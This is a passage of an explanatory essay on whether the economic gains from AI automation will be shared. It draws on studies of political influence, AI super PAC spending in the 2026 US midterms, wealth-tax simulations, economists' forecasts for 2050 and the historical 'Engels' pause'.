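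It is unclear from the comparison what the political equivalent of a gym would be. The power to destroy is also a poor basis for democracy, since a small violent group may have more of it than a peaceful majority. Relying on it would give governments a strong reason to watch everyone closely, which would make ordinary protest harder too.

Pensioners are a better example of people with political power who do little paid work. About 35 percent of Americans aged 65 and over were poor in 1959, compared with about 10 percent now, largely because Congress expanded Social Security. Retired people vote in large numbers, and politicians rarely dare to cut their benefits. But most pensioners paid into the system for decades, and workers support it partly because they expect to retire. People who had never had a job would need another basis for claiming benefits. The example is also evidence only about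 democracies. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research organisation, estimates that about one person in eight lives in a liberal democracy.

### Whose preferences become policy

Even in a democracy, the government may pay more attention to the rich. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared opinion polls on 1,779 proposed changes in US policy between 1981 and 2002 with what the government did over the next four years. The government adopted 18 percent of the changes that only a fifth of affluent Americans supported, and 45 percent of those that four fifths supported. After accounting for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, they found that the preferences of the median American had almost no measurable effect.

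The result is less dramatic than it sounds, because people with middle and high incomes usually agree. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (*When Do the Rich Win?*, 2017) found that majorities of both groups took the same side on about 90 percent of these proposals. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time. Omar Bashir (*Testing Inferences about American Politics*, 2015) adds that when two groups' preferences are this similar, the statistical method can miss the middle group's influence. Gilens had already argued in *Affluence and Influence* (2012) that policy follows the affluent when the two groups' views differ substantially.

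The study also didn't measure the influence of people as rich as the owners of AI companies. Gilens and Page's affluent Americans were at the 90th percentile of income, which was about $146,000 in 2012. A billionaire might have far more influence and want different policies. The finding most relevant to sharing may be that even when 80 percent of the public wanted a change, the government made it only 43 percent of the time. Sharing the gains from AI requires new laws, so owners who oppose it only have to keep those laws from passing.

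In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 20 countries over two centuries and found that mass warfare reliably led to high taxes on the rich, while high inequality and universal suffrage did not. Countries that drafted large armies for the world wars raised their top rates much more than those that did not. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage argue that people thought it fair for the rich to sacrifice too when poor men had to risk their lives and factory owners profited from the war. Governments may simply have needed money to fight, but the arguments politicians used at the time fit the fairness explanation.

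This suggests that inequality alone will not produce high taxes. Modern armies need fewer soldiers, and autonomous weapons may reduce the number further. But in Scheve and Stasavage's theory, people may also accept high taxes on the rich if they believe the state has given the rich an unfair advantage. AI companies trained their models on text and pictures made by millions of people, mostly without paying them, and some have benefited from government contracts and tax breaks. A tax on AI profits might win more support as compensation for these advantages than as a way to reduce inequality.

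### AI in the 2026 US elections

In June 2026, the research firm Verasight found that 69 percent of Americans supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Support was still 64 percent when the question mentioned that Senator Bernie Sanders backed the plan (Diamant, 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*). Safety rules were more popular, with 89 percent wanting companies to publish their safety tests and 81 percent wanting the government to be able to block risky systems.

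CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), a much larger survey, tested whether support for 79 economic policies survives opposing arguments. Respondents read a short argument for and against a policy and then had to choose a side. Sixty-one of the policies had more supporters than opponents. Programmes for jobs and training were clearly more popular than taxes, income support or shared ownership. CSAIP wants the gains from AI to reach all Americans, so it has an interest in finding support. But it also warns that popular policies may be too small for the problem. Retraining, for example, helps only if there are still jobs to train for.

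The November midterm elections were the first big test of the AI industry's political money. Much of it went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), which uses a different tracker, puts the total at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules.

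The main group on the light-regulation side, Leading the Future, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife were among its other biggest donors. The group lost all three general-election races that Gage considers competitive. In South Carolina, its affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Before the election, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

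These defeats do not prove that voters rejected AI money. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most Republicans lost whichever side of the AI debate supported them. Public First is a network that wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Most of its Republicans also lost, while its Democrats won. A June primary in New York is more informative, because both leading candidates were Democrats. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get an opponent of regulation.

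Super PACs' claims of success need similar care. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that these groups can raise their win rates by spending small amounts in races their candidates are sure to win anyway. Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency group, claimed victory in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

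Observers disagree about how much AI mattered to voters in the 2026 midterms. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56 percent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but some of them may have chosen the same party anyway. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judges that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) gives AI more weight and thinks anger about data centres helped Democrats win. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

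None of this directly tested whether owners can stop redistribution. Wealthy people from the AI industry financed both sides, which mostly disagreed about safety rules and whether federal law should override state laws. Much more money would be at stake in a fight over ownership. Shareholders would lose an estimated $7 trillion to Sanders's fund, and the $79 million that AI super PACs spent is about 0.001 percent of that. If a law creating the fund had a real chance of passing, shareholders would have reason to spend far more.

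### What has become law

So far, American lawmakers have done more about AI safety than about sharing the gains from AI. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a strong federal safety law in early 2027 that requires testing of the most powerful models, though President Trump would have to sign it. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed Sanders's bill or any other law giving the public a share of AI companies' profits. No details of Trump's talks with the companies about government stakes were public as of July, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

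The Trump Accounts for children are the closest thing to an ownership policy, though they are not specifically about AI. The 2025 law that created them also lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of new equipment, including AI chips, from their taxable profits. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law as a whole would cost households in the poorest tenth about $1,200 a year and give those in the richest tenth about $13,600.

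Some owners may voluntarily share a little. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may see a public fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. A government that owned 5 percent of a company would be less likely to let it fail. But this gives owners no reason to agree to anything like 50 percent.

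*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) shows in a model that when AI raises total output, the workers who benefit could in principle compensate those who lose and still be better off. It mentions the American Populists of the 1890s as an example of how technological disruption can lead to demands for redistribution. Such demands can take a long time to succeed. The Populist Party called for a graduated income tax in 1892, and Congress passed an income tax two years later, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1895. A lasting income tax required a constitutional amendment, which was ratified in 1913, 21 years after the party's call. That is about as long as the slower of Korinek and Suh's two routes to full automation, and much longer than the faster one, which takes five years.

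## Outcomes between the two

A society could spend decades arguing over how to share what machines produce. Its people would live somewhere between Hawking's two outcomes during that time, and they may never reach either. Each outcome combines answers to four questions: how much paid work remains, how equally people share income, how equally they hold wealth and power, and how much the economy produces. If each had only two possible answers, there would be sixteen combinations, of which Hawking described two.

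### Four separate questions

| Example | Paid work | Income | Wealth and power | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking's bad outcome | Scarce | Unequal | Concentrated | Plentiful |
| Hawking's good outcome | Optional | Shared | Not specified | Plentiful |
| United States in 2026 | Common | Unequal | Concentrated | High, but too low for universal leisure |
| Meade's country of servants | Common, badly paid | Unequal | Concentrated | Plentiful |
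| One generous owner | Optional | Shared | Concentrated | Plentiful |
| Equal ownership, no extra output | Scarce | Shared | Shared | Same as before |

The United States already combines high employment with extreme wealth inequality. About four in five people aged 25 to 54 have a job, while the richest tenth of households hold around 70 percent of the wealth.

The generous owner is the one villager who owns an AI that can do every job. Even if she gave everyone else as much as she kept, they would have income but no power. In the last row, machines take over half the work, but total output stays the same. Equal owners would share the income and have more free time, but they would be no richer than before.

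The writer Peter Frase sorts possible futures differently in his book *Four Futures* (2016). He assumes machines have taken over nearly all work, then asks whether resources are abundant or ecological limits keep them scarce, and whether people live as equals or in a hierarchy. Frase calls abundance with equality communism and scarcity with equality socialism, in which people plan together how to use limited resources. In rentism, machines could make plenty for everyone, but a few people own the patents and copyrights and charge for every use. In exterminism, resources are scarce and the rich no longer need workers, so they have a reason to shut the poor out or even kill them.

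Frase's exterminism is worse than Hawking's bad outcome, and his socialism is a fair society without luxury. But he treats income and power as a single question, so his scheme has no place for the generous owner. It also has no place for an economy in which most people still work.

### A basic income without shared wealth

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) compared how different taxes would affect wealth as machines take over most work. The simulation follows 2,000 people over 600 periods, along with companies, a government and the rest of the world. Capital does half of all tasks at the start and about 95 percent at the end. Some people persistently earn higher returns on their wealth than others, which widens the gaps in wealth. In each period, newcomers with little wealth replace about 2 percent of the population.

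Without any government, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63. An income tax that pays for a basic income lowers it only to 0.58, while a 2 percent tax on wealth lowers it to about 0.15. A society could therefore give everyone a regular income and still leave ownership almost as concentrated as before.

Wossnig's simulated people try to avoid the wealth tax by declaring less of their wealth as the rate rises and by moving about 2 percent of it abroad for each percentage point of tax. This avoidance hardly changes the result, and a tax of 1 percent already brings the coefficient down to 0.19. But Wossnig warns that the simulation probably overstates the tax's effect, because the government takes company shares at book value and the share price never falls.

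The government also ends up owning most of the capital. Wealth is then much more equal among households, but power over the economy may still be unequal, because it depends on who controls the government. A separate problem is that the government's debt grows without limit if it promises a basic income and collects only a 15 percent income tax.

To find out which assumptions matter most, Wossnig varied eight of them at once. Differences in returns had the largest effect on wealth inequality, accounting for about 61 percent of its variation, counting their interactions with other assumptions. When the typical difference in returns rises from 3 to 7 percentage points, the Gini coefficient without taxes rises from 0.44 to 0.75. The government's finances depend almost entirely on how easily capital replaces labour. Wossnig sets the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.6, which may be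 too low for advanced AI.

The simulation also starts with less inequality than the United States has, since the richest tenth hold about 53 percent of wealth in the untaxed case, well below the actual American share. Its ranking of policies is therefore more useful than its exact numbers.

### Gradual change, a jobless boom or a stall

In a February 2026 speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr describes three scenarios that differ in how fast AI improves and spreads. In the first, businesses adopt AI gradually, and productivity grows at least as fast as in the late 1990s. Unemployment may rise for a while as people retrain, but real wages go up. In the second, a "jobless boom", AI agents and robots replace workers so quickly that layoffs soar and a large part of the population can no longer find work. In the third, progress stalls because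 developers run short of data, electricity or money.

Only the jobless boom leads to Hawking's choice between sharing and poverty, and Barr does not say which would happen. He says society would have to rethink the safety net to keep the gains from going to a few owners and AI superstars. Under gradual adoption, most people gain, although owners may gain far more. After a stall, there is little extra to share, and the main danger is in the financial system. Barr cites an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion in new debt over five years, and compares the risk to the financial stress that followed American railway expansion in the late nineteenth century. A crash could make wealth more equal while also putting many people out of work.

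In February, Barr thought the evidence fitted gradual adoption best. Only 17 percent of US businesses reported using AI in December 2025, and most of those were still experimenting. AI has kept improving quickly since then, so a stall in its abilities looks less likely. It is still uncertain how fast businesses will adopt it and whether investors will get their money back. Barr also noted that different industries could follow different scenarios.

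Similar rates of progress can leave different amounts of work. Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI* compares two scenarios with similar productivity gains. Workers move into new jobs in the scenario with flexible labour markets, but many stay unemployed in the one with rigid markets.

### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected numerical forecasts of such possibilities from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of very accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

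Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI is an assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today, but businesses did not have to be using it yet.

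On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 39 percent, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. AI experts gave rapid progress 16 percent, superforecasters 13 percent and the public 18 percent.

The table shows the median economist's forecasts for the United States in 2050. The range in the last column is meant to have an 80 percent chance of containing the true value.

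| Measure | Recent value | All scenarios considered | Rapid progress | Range with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 45.5% to 61.0% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 3.2% to 10.7% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 69.9% to 85.2% |

Even with rapid progress, economists expected an outcome between the two Hawking described. With participation at 55 percent and unemployment at 6 percent, about 52 percent of adults would have a job, compared with 60 percent at the start of 2025. Karger and colleagues attribute a loss of about 10 million workers to AI and the rest of the decline mostly to an ageing population. Economists also predicted that average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, would fall from 6.7 to 6.5 despite the extra free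 time.

Economists also expected typical households to become richer, but only slowly. With rapid progress, median household income would rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050 after inflation, a gain of 24 percent. Total output would grow to about 2.3 times its 2025 level. Population growth explains part of the difference between income and output growth, and the two forecasts are medians from separate questions, so they may not describe any one economist's view. Still, most of the gains seem likely to go to people with above-median incomes. Economists expected the labour share to fall from about 55 to 45 percent.

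The other groups broadly agreed, with a few large differences. AI experts predicted growth of 5.3 percent and unemployment of 8 percent in the rapid scenario. Superforecasters expected the richest tenth to hold only 75 percent of wealth.

The median forecasts don't capture a serious risk. When the researchers combined all the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario, they found about a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation would fall below 45 percent, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

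Only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted finished the survey, so the economists who answered may not be typical. The researchers adjusted the results for experience and continent, which changed little, but could not adjust for any unusual interest in AI. They also suspect that respondents relied too much on past trends, because the survey showed historical data next to each question.

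### Whether 14 percent is now too low

Opinions may already have been shifting when the survey closed. In February 2026, the median economist in a separate panel that answered similar questions gave rapid progress a 20 percent probability. In the main survey, the median was 10 percent and the average was 14 percent. The panel had different members, so the higher figure may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

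AI has advanced quickly since then, especially in mathematics and programming, so 14 percent now looks too low for the part of the rapid scenario that involves mental work. But the scenario also requires robots that can work in any home or factory, and progress in mathematics is much weaker evidence about robots.

Raising the probability of rapid progress would change the economists' overall forecasts only modestly. Weighting their medians for the three scenarios by the original probabilities gives growth of about 2.6 percent and participation of 57.6 percent in 2050. With a 50 percent probability of rapid progress, the figures would be 3.0 percent and 56.5 percent. Anyone who predicts something like Hawking's outcomes must also disagree with the economists about what very capable AI would do to the economy.

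The economists differ most from one another about the effects of a given level of AI. This disagreement accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in their forecasts of labor force participation in 2050, while disagreement about how likely each level was accounted for only 0.2 percent. Most of the remainder was individual economists' own uncertainty. This contradicts an earlier argument by the economist Tom Cunningham that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. However, two economists reading the same scenario might imagine AI with different abilities, in which case some of their apparent disagreement about economics would be about AI.

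### What respondents thought of six policies

Respondents also judged six policies and estimated what each would do to growth and participation by 2030.

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Economists' estimated effect on participation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for two years | 72% | 79% | +0.5 to +1 |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of former pay for up to 18 months | 62% | 64% | 0 |
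| Basic income of $1,000 a month | 37% | 48% | −2 |
| Federal AI programme costing 0.4% of GDP a year | 35% or 56% | 45% | 0 |
| Tax on AI companies' heavy electricity use, paid out to consumers | 31% | 55% | 0 |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 14% | 57% | +1 to +2 |

The share of economists who supported the federal AI programme is unclear. The paper's text puts it at 56 percent, but its chart seems to show 35 percent for economists and 56 percent for AI experts. The economists expected the programme to add 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth, retraining to add 0.1 or 0.2, and the other four policies to have no effect on growth.

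Economists expected the job guarantee to raise labour force participation most, yet 57 percent opposed it, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. Forty-six percent opposed the electricity tax and 38 percent the basic income. Their main objections to the basic income were that people would work less and that the 15 percent value added tax to fund it would hold back the economy. Many supported better unemployment benefits even though they expected no effect on growth or participation.

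The researchers asked about support without specifying a scenario, so the answers do not show what economists would want if AI had already replaced most workers. Some respondents wrote that rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable, and several economists doubted that retraining could keep up. The median economist gave the basic income and the job guarantee each less than a 1 percent chance of becoming law by the end of 2026.

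### Decades of stagnant wages

Even if most people eventually gain from automation, they may have to wait decades. In a 2009 article, the economic historian Robert Allen called one such delay "Engels' pause". Between 1780 and 1840, by the estimates he used, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent but real wages by only 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. The pause is named after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, when wages were beginning to catch up.

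Allen attributes the pause to new technology, which increased the demand for capital and so raised profits at the expense of wages. Capitalists reinvested much of their profit, and the growing stock of machines eventually made workers more productive and better paid. Estimates of the pause's length depend on the wage data used, and the economic historian Gregory Clark estimates that wages began to rise earlier.

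An observer in 1840 could have concluded that industry enriched only a few, though by 1900 it appeared to benefit nearly everyone. A weaver who started work in 1780 would not have lived to see that change. Barr expects AI's disruption of the labour market to be painful but fairly short. But he also notes that people who start their careers in a weak labour market can earn less for years afterwards, and that past efforts to help displaced workers have a discouraging record.

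British wages caught up because the new machines still needed workers. If AI and robots can eventually run without workers, more investment will not end the pause in the same way. Wages could also rise for years before they collapse, as in some of Korinek and Suh's examples. A good or bad decade for wages would therefore not show which outcome a country was heading for.

### Rich and poor countries

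A country could share its wealth equally at home while people elsewhere became relatively poorer. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. They had many workers with little equipment, so imported machines and methods raised output quickly. Trammell and Patel, citing the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that poor countries will lose this advantage once machines can run without workers.

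Suppose a rich country has 100 units of capital per person and a poor one has 25. While production needs labour, output per person is the square root of capital per person, or 10 units in the rich country and 5 in the poor one. Another unit of capital adds twice as much output in the poor country, so investors have a reason to build there. After full automation, each unit of capital produces the same amount everywhere. The rich country's output per person is then four times the poor country's instead of twice, and investors no longer have that reason to choose the poor country. Countries with the right natural resources may still be able to catch up. The Gulf states, for example, have attracted American data centres.

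The outcome also depends on who owns the AI. Wossnig also simulated a country like Britain that pays foreign companies about 13 percent of its output in licence fees to use their AI. These fees are much like those in Frase's rentism. Ordinary corporate tax misses them because the companies that pay them can deduct them as a cost. If the foreign owners reinvest the fees in the country, they end up with about 70 percent of its capital in the simulation.

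A 15 percent tax on the income from robots lowers that share only to 64 percent, because it does not apply to the licence fees. A 10 percent levy on AI revenue lowers it to 51 percent, and a 30 percent tax on the fees as they leave the country, with the proceeds paid out to residents, lowers it to 40 percent. Tax treaties would usually prevent a country from taxing the fees at such a high rate.

These ownership figures depend on the assumption that foreign owners can spend their fees only on the country's assets. If they could buy its goods instead, the country would lose the same income but might keep ownership of its assets. The size of the fees is also an assumption about a mature AI market, not an estimate from current data.

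National inequality figures can hide this loss. In the simulation, the wealth Gini is about 0.54 when foreigners own the AI and 0.60 when residents do. The country with foreign owners seems more equal only because the people who collect the fees live abroad.

Oxford Economics expects the G7 countries to gain the most from AI, and expects considerably smaller gains in economies with weaker digital connections, such as India. But if competition makes AI tutoring and medical advice cheap, people in poor countries could live better than they do now, even as their incomes fall further behind those in rich countries.
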